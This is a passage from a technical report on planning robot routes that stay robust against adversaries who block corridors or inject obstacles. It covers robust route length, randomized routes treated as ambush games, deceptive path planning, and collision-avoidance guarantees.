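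The same problem is also called the "anti-risk path" problem. Ghiyasvand and Keshtkar (2016), in *Finding a contra-risk path between two nodes in undirected graphs*, credit Xiao and colleagues with defining it in 2009. Mahadeokar and Saxena (2014), in *Faster algorithm to find anti-risk path between two nodes*, reduced the running time to O(m + n log n). They assume that every edge in the network has a detour, which isn't true of many buildings. If the office is at the end of a dead-end corridor, one crate can cut it off, so every route to it has an infinite robust length. The defender can still compare routes up to the start of the corridor and guard the corridor itself in some other way.

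### Meeting a deadline

Adjiashvili and Senatore also solve a variant for deliveries that must arrive by a certain time, such as an organ on its way to a transplant. It finds the shortest ordinary route whose robust length is at most B. The algorithm is Dijkstra's, run from the start, with one extra condition. It extends a route from u to v only if

g(u) + D_uv(u) ≤ B

Suppose the robot moves at half a metre per second and has two minutes, so the distance limit B is 60 m. Corridor A just qualifies, and the algorithm chooses it because it is shorter. If the robot has only 100 seconds, the limit is 50 m. The search then reaches the 14 m mark in corridor A, where a blockage ahead would bring the total to 14 + 14 + 24 = 52 m, so it rejects corridor A and returns corridor B. With a limit below 30 m, no route qualifies.

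A defender can run this for several values of B to see how much extra ordinary travel each improvement in the worst case requires. Before doing so, the defender has to subtract from the deadline the time the robot spends noticing an obstacle, waiting and turning round.

### Turning a costmap into a graph

As with the competitive ratios, the defender needs a map of aisles and junctions rather than a costmap. A costmap is a graph of neighbouring cells, and removing one edge usually adds only a few centimetres to a route, so nearly every route would seem to have short detours.

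Long aisles also need marks along them, because the model assumes that the robot discovers a blocked edge at its near end. If corridor A were a single edge, the robot would learn of any blockage at the entrance and never have to turn back. The length of the edges therefore changes the result a great deal:

| Length of each edge in corridor A | Robust length of A |
| --- | --- |
| 20 m (no marks) | 24 m |
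| 10 m | 44 m |
| 2 m | 60 m |
| 5 cm | 63.9 m |

Without marks, A (24 m) would appear safer than B (30 m), and the defender would choose the wrong corridor. To defend against map injection, the defender should place the last mark about as close to the end of the aisle as the robot could be when the adversary strikes. For a physical crate, the result is an upper limit because the robot may see the crate earlier.

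An obstacle can also block several edges at once, as a crate in a junction does. A row of pallets may close an aisle and its side exits. *Optimal shortest path set problem in undirected graphs* (2015) treats a similar case, in which consecutive edges fail together with the junctions between them. Lee and Ornik (2026), in *Navigating in Uncertain Environments with Heterogeneous Visibility*, model obstacles on a grid by choosing a centre and removing all the edges between nodes within a set number of steps of it.

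The robust-length algorithm can handle either kind of obstacle. The defender computes D_e(u) with the whole obstacle in place and, if several obstacle positions could block e, keeps the largest value. The site audit already produces these distances. Steps 2 to 5 stay the same, because the detour distance doesn't depend on how the robot reached u. The result may be too pessimistic for a long obstacle that the robot would have met earlier on its route, but it won't be too optimistic for the obstacles tested.

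Lee and Ornik's main interest is in places with a good view, from which a robot can check distant edges before committing to a route. Their planner samples many possible blockages, notes which edges the resulting shortest routes use most, and gives a route credit for letting the robot see those edges. On a small grid where each bottleneck had a 50% chance of being blocked, they compared three planners over 128 runs:

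| Planner | Mean travel cost | Standard deviation | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest route, replanned when blocked | 43.75 | 16.05 | 2.5 ms |
| Lee and Ornik | 36.00 | 6.00 | 94 ms |
| Earlier method that checks every combination of blockages | 34.00 | 0.00 | 11,083 ms |

In a warehouse, the robot might cross an open hall with a view down several aisles instead of entering the nearest aisle. This could help against crates left in advance, though the bottlenecks in the test were blocked at random. Like a longer sensor range, it does little against obstacles injected into the map late.

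### Several obstacles and a closed retreat

For k blocked edges, Adjiashvili and Senatore apply the maximum rule repeatedly. Let y_k(v, E) be the best worst-case distance from v on a map with edges E when the adversary has k blockages left. Then

y_k(v, E) = min over u of max{ ℓ(vu) + y_k(u, E), y_{k−1}(v, E without vu) }

If the adversary blocks the edge to u, the robot stays at v, the map has one fewer edge, and the adversary has one fewer blockage left. Otherwise the robot moves to u. The calculation takes O(m^k log n) time. On a map with m = 300 edges, m^k is 90,000 for k = 2 blockages, 27 million for k = 3 and 2.4 trillion for k = 5, so the calculation is practical only for small k.

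Bar-Noy and Schieber (1991), in *The Canadian Traveller Problem*, earlier found a strategy that minimizes worst-case travel time for k blockages. Their method also runs in polynomial time for any fixed k. They proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete when k can grow with the map, so a fast algorithm for the general case is very unlikely. Adjiashvili and Senatore listed the difficulty for variable k as an open question, but the 1991 result seems to have settled it.

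The formula for y_k also covers an adversary who closes the way back, because its second term lets the remaining blockages fall anywhere on the map, including on edges the robot has already crossed. This makes the formula stricter than the problem Adjiashvili and Senatore define, in which all the blocked edges are chosen in advance. Two crates can trap a robot between them in any aisle, as in corridor A, so for k = 2 the formula returns infinity for every route through an aisle with marks. That result is correct for a reactive adversary, but it doesn't help the defender choose between routes.

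If the defender can keep crossed aisles open, for example by having staff watch them, a modified calculation ranks routes for two blockages. For each edge e on a candidate route, it removes e and runs the one-blockage algorithm on the remaining map. It leaves the detour term out of the maximum for edges the robot has already crossed, since the adversary can't block them. It then adds the distance travelled before e to the label at the point where the robot reaches e, and ranks the route by the largest of these totals. This takes about one run per edge.

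If crossed aisles may close, the defender can at least shorten the stretches without exits. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s spends 40 seconds in corridor A, which gives a person with a second crate plenty of time to block the entrance. With a side passage every 6 m, that person has at most 12 seconds before the robot reaches another exit.

### Detour tables for several failures

After finding several blockages, the robot needs the shortest way around all of them. *A Simple Optimal Algorithm for Directed Multi-Failure Replacement Paths* (Harada and Terao, November 2026) gives a faster way to compute these distances in advance. For a given start and goal, the algorithm finds the distance for every set of up to f failed edges. It takes O(n³ log n) time for three failures and O(n^f) for any fixed f of four or more. The list of answers alone can have on the order of n^f entries, so no algorithm can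 be asymptotically faster for four or more failures. Harada and Terao developed the main ideas largely with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The algorithm removes junctions from the map one at a time and replaces the routes through them with shortcuts. Between each pair of remaining junctions, it keeps the f + 1 shortest shortcuts, each beginning with a different edge. It prepares a reduced map for every possible set of failures, so that only the first edge of a shortcut can fail. At least one shortcut therefore remains usable after f failures.

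These tables are for a robot that knows all the failures before leaving, so a table for trips from the loading bay leaves out the 36 m that a late discovery wastes in corridor A. A version for all pairs of junctions gives distances from the robot's current position, but it doesn't show which route to try first. On a warehouse map, where only a few aisles meet at each junction, repeated runs of an older one-failure algorithm are nearly as fast if the aisles are two-way, so the improvement matters more on sites with one-way aisles.

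### Greedy replanning compared with the best strategy

Adjiashvili and Senatore proved that, in the worst case, a robot that replans greedily can travel up to 2^(k+1) − 1 times as far as one that follows the best strategy. Their example for k = 2 has three direct aisles from start to goal, each M + 1 metres long. A side route runs M metres from the start to junction u₁, then another 2M metres to junction u₂. Both junctions have a door straight to the goal, and the adversary blocks both doors.

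With M = 20, the greedy robot goes to u₁, because 20 m is shorter than 21 m. It finds the door blocked and compares 40 m through u₂ with 41 m back through the start, so it continues to u₂. That door is blocked too. The robot drives 60 m back to the start and takes a direct aisle, for a total of

20 + 40 + 60 + 21 = 141 m

The best strategy is to take a direct aisle from the beginning. Even if the adversary blocks two of the three, the robot discovers this at the start and travels only 21 m. In general, the distances are 7M + 1 and M + 1, and their ratio approaches 7 as M grows.

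The proof that the ratio can't be higher works one blockage at a time. Let W be the worst-case distance of the best strategy. With one blockage, the robot has driven at most W when it meets the obstacle. It could go back to the start and follow the best strategy's route, which adds at most 2W. The greedy robot picks the shortest remaining route, so its total is at most 3W. By the same argument, a second blockage raises the limit to 3W + 3W + W = 7W.

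Xu and colleagues obtained the same expression for a competitive ratio, which divides by the distance of a traveller who knows every blockage in advance. Adjiashvili and Senatore instead divide by the worst-case distance of the best strategy, which must discover blockages as the robot does.

The two measures can differ widely. A robot that faces three identical 20 m corridors, with crates at the far ends of the first two it tries, drives 100 m and has a competitive ratio of 5. But every strategy has a worst case of at least 100 m here, so the robot's ratio to the best strategy is 1. A high competitive ratio may therefore mean that no choice of route would shorten the worst case in that building. If the robot's distance is also far above the best strategy's worst case, the defender can reduce it by choosing routes differently.

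### Evidence from robots

No published robot trial appears to have tested routes chosen by robust length, with or without an adversary. The guarantees are proofs about graphs, so a site would have to check how well its own graph matches the robot's actual travel.

Some related planners have run on real robots. The OSCAR robot of Sahak and colleagues followed a graph of taught routes through an atrium, with an expected delay added to each edge. In simulation, its decisions took less than 0.2 seconds on average on graphs of up to 1,024 junctions, which is fast enough to plan during a run. But OSCAR minimises the average time to the goal, so it can favour a route with a bad worst case.

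*Homotopy-Aware Corridor Generation without Predefined Reference Paths* (2026) describes a planner that keeps five alternative corridors ready. The researchers moved obstacles or added unknown ones in 15 trials with two ground robots and a quadrotor, and the robots always reached the goal without a collision. In three representative trials, each update took between 0.14 and 0.36 seconds. However, the researchers didn't choose the obstacles to cause the longest possible detour. Having an alternative corridor ready also doesn't shorten the trip back to it.

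*Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025) offers a compromise between planning for the average case and planning for the worst, tested on maps of Mars rather than on a rover. The planner minimises the average cost of the worst share α of outcomes. With α = 1, it averages over all outcomes and first tries two uncertain shortcuts. With α = 0.5 it skips one of them, and with α = 0.4 it skips both, which makes the trip longer when the shortcuts would have been open. A warehouse could likewise use α to set how much extra travel to accept on ordinary trips. However, the method needs a probability for each blockage, and past traffic doesn't reliably predict where an adversary will put the next crate.

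## Making the route hard to predict

If a robot always chooses the route with the shortest robust length, it takes the same route every day. An adversary can watch it for a week, find the most damaging spot, and leave a crate there overnight. The program by Szvoren and colleagues also depends on a predictable route. If the robot picks one of several routes at random, an adversary who prepares in advance has to guess which one it will take.

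### The two corridors as a game

Suppose an adversary can leave one obstacle overnight, in corridor A or corridor B, where the robot discovers it only on arrival. The robot chooses a corridor in the morning without knowing which one is blocked. The trip lengths are:

| | Adversary blocks A | Adversary blocks B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot takes A | 60 m | 20 m |
| Robot takes B | 24 m | 30 m |

A fixed choice has a worst case equal to the corridor's robust length, 60 m for A and 30 m for B. The robot can also use a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. If it takes A with probability p, its average trip is

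24 + 36p metres if the adversary blocks A

30 − 10p metres if the adversary blocks B

The adversary picks whichever is larger, so the robot does best when the two are equal. This happens at p = 6/46, or about 13%, where the average is 28.7 m whichever corridor the adversary blocks. The adversary's best mixture blocks A about 22% of the time, which makes the robot average 28.7 m in either corridor. These two mixtures form an equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing only its own mixture.

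The robot saves only 1.3 m on average over always taking B, because the trip is so long when it finds A blocked. If both sides play the equilibrium, the robot meets the obstacle in A on about 3% of trips and travels 60 m on each of them. Always taking B is therefore safer for a delivery with a firm deadline.

Random choice helps much more when the routes are about equally good, as with the identical corridors discussed earlier. With two 20 m corridors and an obstacle 18 m along one of them, tossing a coin instead of always taking the blocked corridor cuts the average trip from 56 m to 38 m. The choice has to be truly random, since an adversary would soon notice if the robot alternated between corridors.

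### When the adversary sees the choice first

A reactive adversary can wait until the robot has entered a corridor and then block that one. The trip is now 60 m through A and 30 m through B, so the same mixture averages

0.13 × 60 + 0.87 × 30 = 33.9 m

This is 3.9 m worse than always taking B. The robot can no longer gain from uncertainty, so it should never go through A.

A defender may not know which kind of adversary to expect. The random mixture of routes saves 1.3 m against an adversary who prepares in advance, such as by leaving crates overnight, but loses 3.9 m against one who reacts, such as by timed injection. The mixture is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of facing a reactive adversary is below 1.3/(1.3 + 3.9), or 25%.

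Random routes also fail if the adversary can read the planned route from the robot's software. An outsider who reruns A* would guess wrong on some trips, but malicious code inside the global planner, like the code in the Go1 trials, would have the route as soon as the robot chose it. An intruder who can read the messages from the global planner to the local planner would learn it almost as quickly. Random routing therefore needs the message encryption and permissions described earlier.

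### Ambush games on larger maps

Researchers have studied the same problem for convoys. In the game that Boidot and Feron (2012), in *Planning Random path distributions for ambush games in unstructured environments*, solved, a convoy picks a route through a network and an ambusher picks one junction. Both commit before the trip starts. If the convoy passes through junction j with probability P_j, and an ambush there would cost it α_j, the convoy chooses its probabilities to minimise

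max over j of α_j × P_j

The convoy avoids relying too heavily on any one junction, especially a dangerous one. Linear programming, a standard method, finds the best probabilities while requiring that the convoy leave each junction as often as it enters.

*Optimal players policies for discrete and continuous ambush games* (Boidot, Marzuoli and Feron, 2016) proves that when an ambush is equally damaging wherever it happens, the lowest ambush probability the convoy can guarantee is 1/κ. Here κ is the largest number of routes that share no junction between the start and the goal. The convoy picks one of those κ routes with equal probability. The ambusher does best by choosing with equal probability among κ junctions that together block every route to the goal. With three separate routes, the ambusher succeeds one time in three. If every route goes through the same door, κ is 1 and choosing at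 random doesn't help.

Boidot and colleagues assume that an ambusher on open ground can catch anything within a distance R, so separate routes must stay at least 2R apart. One occupied cell stops the centre of the small vehicle described earlier from coming within 24 cm, so a single obstacle may block two routes that are less than 48 cm apart.

Boidot and Feron compared their random planner with two fixed ones on a simulated map:

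| Planner | Average route length | Ambush probability, first trip | Ambush probability, after many trips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random routes | 89.57 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Shortest route | 31.24 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Lowest-risk route | 40.87 | 0.33 | 1 |

The figures for later trips apply to an ambusher who has learned either the fixed route or the probabilities used to choose the random ones. Knowing the probabilities doesn't reveal the route for a given day, so the random planner remains effective against an adversary who knows the defence but has to commit to an ambush in advance.

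The random routes were nearly three times as long as the shortest because the planner ignored distance. Boidot, Marzuoli and Feron (2014), in *A Complete framework for ambush avoidance in realistic environments*, found that such routes could even go round in circles. Both papers fix this by minimising a weighted sum of risk and length:

(1 − λ) × risk + λ × length

With λ = 0.01, the average route length in the 2012 test fell from 89.57 to 33.14, only 6% above the shortest route, but the convoy passed more often through an area where an ambush would do it more harm. In the 2014 tests, a λ of 0.0001 removed the circles with little change in risk.

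Boidot and colleagues also computed routes for the streets of Monaco and for hilly terrain near Fort Irwin in California. They assumed that an ambush would do more damage where the vehicle had to travel slowly. A warehouse operator could instead set α_j to the added detour distance recorded in the site audit, since blocking a robot lengthens its route rather than causing a loss of cargo or lives.

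### The double-oracle algorithm

A defender also needs to consider several blockages at once. Černý, Iyengar and Kroer (2025), in *Contested Route Planning*, give the adversary a budget to spend on blocking road segments, with higher prices near the start and the destination. The budget therefore counts graph edges, weighted by price. The vehicle's total cost is the sum, over every segment e on its route, of

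T(e) + P(e) × y(e)

T(e) is the normal cost of the segment, P(e) is the penalty for crossing it when blocked, and y(e) is 1 if the adversary has blocked it and 0 otherwise. If each corridor in the example is one segment, T is 20 m and P is 40 m for A, while T is 24 m and P is 6 m for B. This gives the same four trip lengths as before. With several blockages, a robot's detours don't simply add up, because one obstacle may close the way around another.

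A large map has far too many routes and sets of blockages to list in a table, and Černý and colleagues proved that finding the exact equilibrium is NP-hard. They use the double-oracle algorithm, which builds a small table and adds only the choices that matter:

1. Start with a few routes for the vehicle and a few sets of blockages for the adversary.
2. Solve the game as if these were the only choices. The result is a mixed strategy for each side.
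3. Search the whole map for the vehicle's best route against the adversary's current mixture. The length of each segment becomes T(e) plus P(e) times the probability that it is blocked, so A* can do the search.
4. Find the adversary's best set of blockages against the vehicle's current mixture. This is a knapsack problem, in which the aim is to pack the most value within a weight limit. The problem is NP-hard, but good algorithms exist for practical sizes.
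5. Add the new route and the new blockages to the table. Repeat from step 2 until neither side can gain more than a small tolerance.

In the two-corridor example, the algorithm might start with the robot taking A and the adversary blocking A. The robot's best reply is to take B, so the algorithm adds B to the table. The adversary's best reply to that is to block B, so the algorithm adds that too. In the next solution, the robot takes A 13% of the time. Neither side can improve on this solution, so the algorithm stops. Here the table ends up containing every option, but on a real map the algorithm usually stops after adding a small fraction of the possible routes.

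*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the algorithm for a robot that had to cross a room without being seen by hidden sensors. On a grid of 54 × 45 cells with 328 possible sensor placements, the algorithm took 8.4 seconds, compared with 104.2 seconds for solving the whole game directly. The robot could not detect the sensors, so it learned nothing useful on the way. A robot that can look down an aisle before entering may do better than it would by following a route planned on this assumption.

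### Results on real road maps

Černý and colleagues developed their model with the US Office of Naval Research and tested it on OpenStreetMap road maps. The test trips included two in Southern California and one in eastern Ukraine. The largest map had 56,410 junctions. With budgets from 1 to 6, the computation took about 1 to 84 seconds, fast enough to prepare a robot's routes before a shift.

The researchers assumed that an attack on a bridge stops the vehicle half the time and an attack on an ordinary road stops it one time in five. The table shows the vehicle's calculated chance of getting through when the adversary has a budget of 6:

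| Trip | Fastest route | Fixed route chosen with attacks in mind | Random routes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miramar to Carlsbad | 3% | 10% | 70% |
| Twentynine Palms to Carlsbad | 2% | 2% | 29% |
| Kramatorsk to Niu-York | 8% | 20% | 71% |

The adversary knows the fixed routes exactly but knows only the probabilities of the random ones, so most of the advantage of random routes depends on keeping secret which route is chosen each day. Twentynine Palms has the worst results because the roads towards Carlsbad run through bottlenecks. With a budget of only 2, the adversary could attack the vehicle on about 99% of trips there.

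The defender also has to estimate the adversary's budget. On the Miramar trip, a plan made for a budget of 1 had a 38% chance of success against a budget of 6, compared with 70% for the plan made for that budget. Overestimating the budget also lowered the chance of success. A plan made for a budget of 6 had a 57% chance against a budget of 3, compared with 85% for the right plan.

These are calculations rather than trials with vehicles, and the percentages don't carry over to a warehouse, where an obstacle usually causes a detour. No published trial appears to have tested random routes on a real robot against obstacles placed in its path or injected into its map.

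### Hiding the destination and the next turn

An adversary who can't read the robot's plan may still guess it by watching. If the robot serves several doors, it can make the guess harder by taking a route that could lead to more than one of them.

*Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) analyses a traveller with two possible destinations. At each step, an observer commits resources to one destination and can't take them back. For a delivery robot, the resources might be crates stacked at one of two doors. The observer's best rule depends on how much new progress the traveller makes towards the more likely destination. If a 1 m move brings the traveller 0.4 m closer to that destination than ever before, the observer commits resources there with probability 0.4.

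Against this rule, deception can't help on trips to the likelier destination. The traveller still sometimes takes a longer path there so that trips to the other destination look similar, and the benefit comes entirely from those other trips. The benefit also depends on the layout. If the two paths separate at once, the traveller may do best to go straight to its goal. In random grids, the average benefit fell as Rostobaya and colleagues added obstacles, although some layouts made deception more useful. Their observer reacts at every step and knows that the traveller may be deceptive, so the result covers a reactive, defence-aware adversary.

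*Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) studies a closer match to an obstacle attack. An observer watches a simulated robot on a grid, guesses its goal, and then places an obstacle at one of several points. The robot moves so that a harmless point looks like the best choice. In one grid, it feinted to the right to get the observer to place the obstacle where it would leave the robot's shortest route open.

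This worked best when the observer acted during a short period that Suttle and colleagues call the critical deception window. It lasted from step 1 to step 5 in one grid and from step 19 to step 30 in the other. During these windows, the deceptive robot did about as well as, or better than, one that planned for the worst case. Outside them, the results were mixed. The observer also assumed that the robot was heading fairly efficiently for its goal, so an observer who expected feints might not fall for them.

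Both methods need more than one plausible destination, so they don't help a robot that always delivers to the same office. Having many destinations can also be a problem. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) notes that some existing methods handle only two.

The robot can also wait until it reaches a junction to choose its next turn. Suppose the planned probabilities bring it to a junction on 60% of all trips and send it left there on 20% of all trips. Once there, it should turn left with probability 0.20/0.60, or one in three. An intruder who reads the plan then learns the route only as far as the next junction. But in corridor A, that stretch is the whole 20 m, which gives the intruder up to 40 seconds to act.

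The choice of solver affects how much of the route stays hidden. Boidot and Feron found that, in a small network, the simplex method, a standard solver, used only three routes, and the first turn revealed the rest of the route. The interior-point method, another standard solver, used seven. A defender who expects to be watched should prefer the solution with more routes, as long as its ambush risk is no higher.

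### The daily cost in extra travel

Randomizing the route makes trips longer on average even when nobody attacks. In the two-corridor example, the mixture averages 23.5 m on an undisturbed trip, compared with 20 m for always taking A. A robot that makes 100 trips a day would drive about 350 m more each day, which takes nearly 12 minutes at half a metre per second.

If the adversary has to prepare in advance and attacks a share s of trips, the mixture averages 23.5 + 5.2s metres, compared with 20 + 40s for always taking A. The mixture is worthwhile once the adversary attacks more than about 10% of trips. Where a site has several routes of nearly equal length, choosing among them at random adds almost no travel, so the defender can do it every day.

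## Avoiding collisions with obstacles that appear late or give chase

Random routes make it harder for an attacker to know where to leave an obstacle overnight, but someone waiting beside the route can still push a trolley in front of the robot. This could cause a collision as well as a delay. Whether the robot can stop in time depends mainly on its speed.

### Stopping distance

A robot keeps moving at full speed until its software reacts to an obstacle, and only then starts to brake. If it travels at speed v, takes t seconds to react and brakes at a rate b, it stops after

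s = v × t + v² / (2b)

A robot moving at speed v and braking at a constant rate b takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so its braking distance is v²/(2b). At 1.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1 m/s², the robot travels 0.45 m before it starts braking and 1.125 m while braking, or about 1.6 m in total. At 0.5 m/s, the total is less than 0.3 m.

If a trolley appears 1 m ahead of the faster robot, braking can't prevent a collision. The robot covers 0.45 m before it starts to slow down, and hits the trolley at about 1.1 m/s. A robot moving at 1 m/s would stop after 0.8 m.

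If a robot moving at 1.5 m/s waited for three matching lidar scans to guard against forged points, it would travel another 0.3 m before braking. The local planner should therefore brake at the first reading, even if the global planner waits for all three.

Near a blind corner, the stopping distance limits the safe speed. If the robot can see s metres of floor ahead, its highest safe speed is

v_max = √((b × t)² + 2 × b × s) − b × t

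With 2 m of visible floor, the speed limit is 1.7 m/s. This is slow enough to avoid a crate left behind the corner, but too fast to avoid a person who walks out towards the robot. A person walking at speed w closes the gap by another w × (t + v/b) metres while the robot stops. If the person walks at 1.5 m/s, the robot's safe speed falls to 0.7 m/s.

*Regulated Pure Pursuit for Robot Path Tracking* (2023) describes a test in which researchers placed an obstacle behind a blind 90-degree corner after the robot had crossed a marked line. They ran three path-following methods ten times each, and the robot stopped in time with all three. With the method that slows down in tight turns, it stopped 24 cm from the obstacle on average, compared with 15 and 16 cm for the others. The researchers kept the line in a fixed position, whereas an adversary would try to place the obstacle as late as possible.

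A robot can slow down at corners without making its trip longer. *Speed Maps* (2021) divides a building into zones with speed limits of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.15 m/s. In one test, where a person stood out of sight around a corner, the robot with speed zones detected the person earlier and left more room than a robot with a single limit of 1.0 m/s. It also reached its goal in 28 seconds, compared with 29.1 for the other robot. It made up the time by driving faster than 1.0 m/s elsewhere, so a robot that already drives at its top speed on the straights would lose time by slowing at corners.

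No speed limit can prevent every collision, because someone can push a trolley into a robot that has already stopped. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore proves a more limited property called passive safety, which means the robot is never moving when a collision happens. The proof accounts for the robot's reaction time and allows obstacles to move in any way below a known top speed.

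A passively safe robot may still stop where an oncoming vehicle can't avoid it. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a stronger property, passive friendly safety, in which the robot leaves others enough room to brake. The proof relies on assumptions about how soon and how hard those others brake. An adversary who wants a collision won't brake at all, so the defender can count only on passive safety.

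### When a collision is already inevitable

A robot is in an inevitable collision state when it can no longer avoid hitting an obstacle, even if it is still some distance away. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) gives the example of a robot driving straight at a wall. Every position closer to the wall than the braking distance v²/(2b) is an inevitable collision state. If the robot can also steer, a collision is inevitable only when neither braking nor turning can prevent it.

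With a chasing obstacle, the outcome also depends on what the obstacle does next. Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability treats the encounter as a game in which the robot tries to keep its distance and the obstacle tries to hit it. The value of a state x is

V(x) = min over γ, max over u of [smallest clearance at any later time]

Here u is the robot's sequence of commands, and γ is the obstacle's strategy for responding to them. The obstacle may respond instantly but can't know future commands. If V(x) is negative, the obstacle can force a collision. Otherwise the robot can escape, provided the obstacle stays within its assumed limits on speed and acceleration.

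A computer can solve the game backwards on a grid of states:

1. Mark every state in which the robot and the obstacle overlap.
2. Mark every state from which the obstacle can force the robot into a marked state within one short time step, whatever the robot does.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no new states.

The number of states grows very quickly with the number of variables. One robot and one obstacle need about five variables: two for their relative position, one for their relative heading, and one for each speed. With 50 grid points per variable, five variables give about 310 million states and six give nearly 16 billion. According to Derajić, five or six variables is the practical limit, and even small problems take seconds to minutes. A robot with a stopping time under two seconds can't wait that long, and each new obstacle may require a new solution.

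Derajić moves most of this work offline by training neural networks on solved examples. The network estimates only a correction, which the robot subtracts from its distance to the nearest obstacle:

safety value = distance − correction, where correction ≥ 0

Because the correction is never negative, the result can't mark a position inside a known obstacle as safe, however inaccurate the network is. The network can still classify a state as safe when a collision is already inevitable. In simulations and trials with ground and flying robots, these methods avoided collisions better than ones based on distance alone, especially around moving obstacles. One version handles systems with up to 13 variables.

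### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a safety score, h, that the controller must keep from falling below zero. The controller may use only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

where dh/dt is the score's rate of change and α is a positive constant. The score can fall quickly while it is high, but must level off as it approaches zero. A program called a safety filter checks each command from the local planner. If a command breaks the rule, the filter replaces it with the closest one that doesn't.

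Suppose the score is the distance to a crate minus a margin of 0.5 m, and α is 1 per second. The robot's speed in metres per second then can't exceed the score. It can drive at up to 1.5 m/s when it is 2 m from the crate and up to 0.5 m/s at 1 m, and it must stop at 0.5 m.

This score is too simple for a real robot. Following the limit at 1.5 m/s would require braking at 1.5 m/s², but the robot in the earlier example can brake at only 1 m/s². At some point, no available command would satisfy the rule. A valid score has to account for how hard the robot can brake and turn, and finding one is difficult except in simple cases.

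*OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a barrier function to filter a robot's commands and protect it from obstacles it can't yet see. The filter assumes that an obstacle could be anywhere in a hidden area and could emerge at any speed up to a set limit. If that limit is 1.5 m/s and the robot needs a clearance of 0.5 m, the danger zone extends 1.7 m beyond the hidden area after 0.8 seconds. The filter allows a command only if the robot could still complete a backup manoeuvre, such as braking, without entering the growing zone. The robot therefore slows down before it reaches a blind crossing.

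Kim and colleagues proved that the filter prevents collisions with every hidden obstacle that moves as assumed. In randomised tests with safety as a strict requirement, it had the highest success rate at every obstacle density, and each calculation took only milliseconds. They also ran it on a real robot. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) simulates a similar precaution, in which a car nearing the crest of a hill slows early enough to stop for a vehicle parked just out of sight.

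Both methods cover obstacles that come out of hidden areas, such as a trolley pushed out from behind a rack, if they stay below the assumed speed. An obstacle injected into the map, however, can appear on floor that the robot has just seen to be empty. The robot can't hit an obstacle that isn't there, but it may brake or swerve suddenly, which could endanger people nearby. Neither method helps with a blindspot attack, where the planner has wrongly left an obstacle out of its map.

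### Obstacles that speed up or turn

Many barrier functions for moving obstacles assume that each obstacle will keep its current speed and direction. Sah, Banday and Keshavan (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Geometric Safety Certificates for Nonholonomic Robots Against Maneuvering Obstacles*, show how an adversary can exploit this assumption. They start from an existing barrier function called DPCBF, which has the score

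h = v_x + λ × v_y² + μ

Here v_x is the obstacle's velocity relative to the robot along the line between them, and v_y is the sideways component. v_x is negative when they are getting closer. Both λ and μ grow with the clearance d, so the robot may approach faster when it is farther away. In a head-on approach v_y is zero, and with the paper's settings μ is 0.505 × d, so the two may approach each other at 2 m/s as long as the clearance is at least 4.0 m.

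The filter calculates how fast h is changing by assuming that the obstacle's velocity is constant. If the obstacle accelerates towards the robot, h falls faster than the filter calculated. Sah and colleagues call this a silent failure because the filter still finds a command that satisfies its rule and raises no alarm. In one simulated run, the rule appeared satisfied in 92% of control cycles, but in 6.9% of them h was actually falling too fast. h dropped to −3.53 and the robot collided.

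Their replacement, AR-DPCBF, reserves a safety margin for whatever the obstacle might do. It summarises the obstacle's ability to manoeuvre in one number:

κ = maximum acceleration + maximum speed × maximum turning rate

In the main simulations, κ was 0.5 + 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.98 m/s². At a relative speed v, the obstacle has about d/v seconds before contact, so it can change its velocity by up to κ × d/v. AR-DPCBF subtracts a share of this from μ:

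μ* = μ − κ × d / (γ × v)

It reduces λ in a similar way. Lowering γ, which was 3 in the simulations, enlarges the margin. The smaller μ* shrinks the set of states that count as safe, so in the head-on approach at 2 m/s, the robot needs a clearance of 5.9 m instead of 4.0 m. This makes the robot react earlier, while it can still get away.

A simpler fix would leave the safe set unchanged and assume that h is always falling as fast as the obstacle could make it fall. Sah and colleagues tested this as a baseline. It protects the robot at the current moment but doesn't stop it from entering states where no command can keep it safe a moment later.

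### Limits of the guarantee

The proof avoids solving the full game because the robot's and the obstacle's manoeuvres affect the score through the same geometric factor. That factor cancels out, which leaves a comparison between κ and the robot's own ability to manoeuvre:

c_min = min{maximum acceleration, v_min² × β_max / ℓ}

Here v_min is the robot's minimum speed, β_max is a steering limit, and ℓ is the distance from the rear axle to the robot's centre of mass. c_min must exceed κ by a margin that depends on the geometry.

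The robot also has to keep moving, because a car-like vehicle can't steer while standing still. Sah and colleagues set a minimum speed of 1.0 m/s, which makes c_min 1.40 m/s². At 0.5 m/s, c_min would be 0.35 m/s², well below the obstacle's 0.98 m/s². The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a robot that slows to 0.5 m/s for a blind corner or stops for a person. Robots that can turn on the spot don't have this steering problem, but the proof doesn't cover them.

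The guarantee also requires a minimum relative speed between the robot and the obstacle, which is at least 0.65 m/s with these settings. It therefore doesn't cover an obstacle that follows the robot at nearly the same velocity, unless that obstacle speeds up. The proof also covers only one obstacle at a time and assumes that the filter can always find a valid command. With several obstacles, the only way to avoid one may lead into another.

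The defender also needs a value for κ. When κ is unknown, AR-DPCBF estimates it from the obstacle's highest acceleration, turning rate and speed in a sliding window of recent observations, plus a margin for sensor noise. In simulation, the estimate was at least as high as the true value 95% to 99% of the time.

This works only if the obstacle shows its full ability in every window, and an adversary has good reason to hide it. A person could walk steadily beside the robot and then break into a run, going from 1.5 to 3.5 m/s in one second. That is an acceleration of 2 m/s², more than the robot's 1.40 m/s². A defender should set a minimum for κ based on what people and vehicles on the site can do. If that minimum is above c_min, the guarantee doesn't apply.

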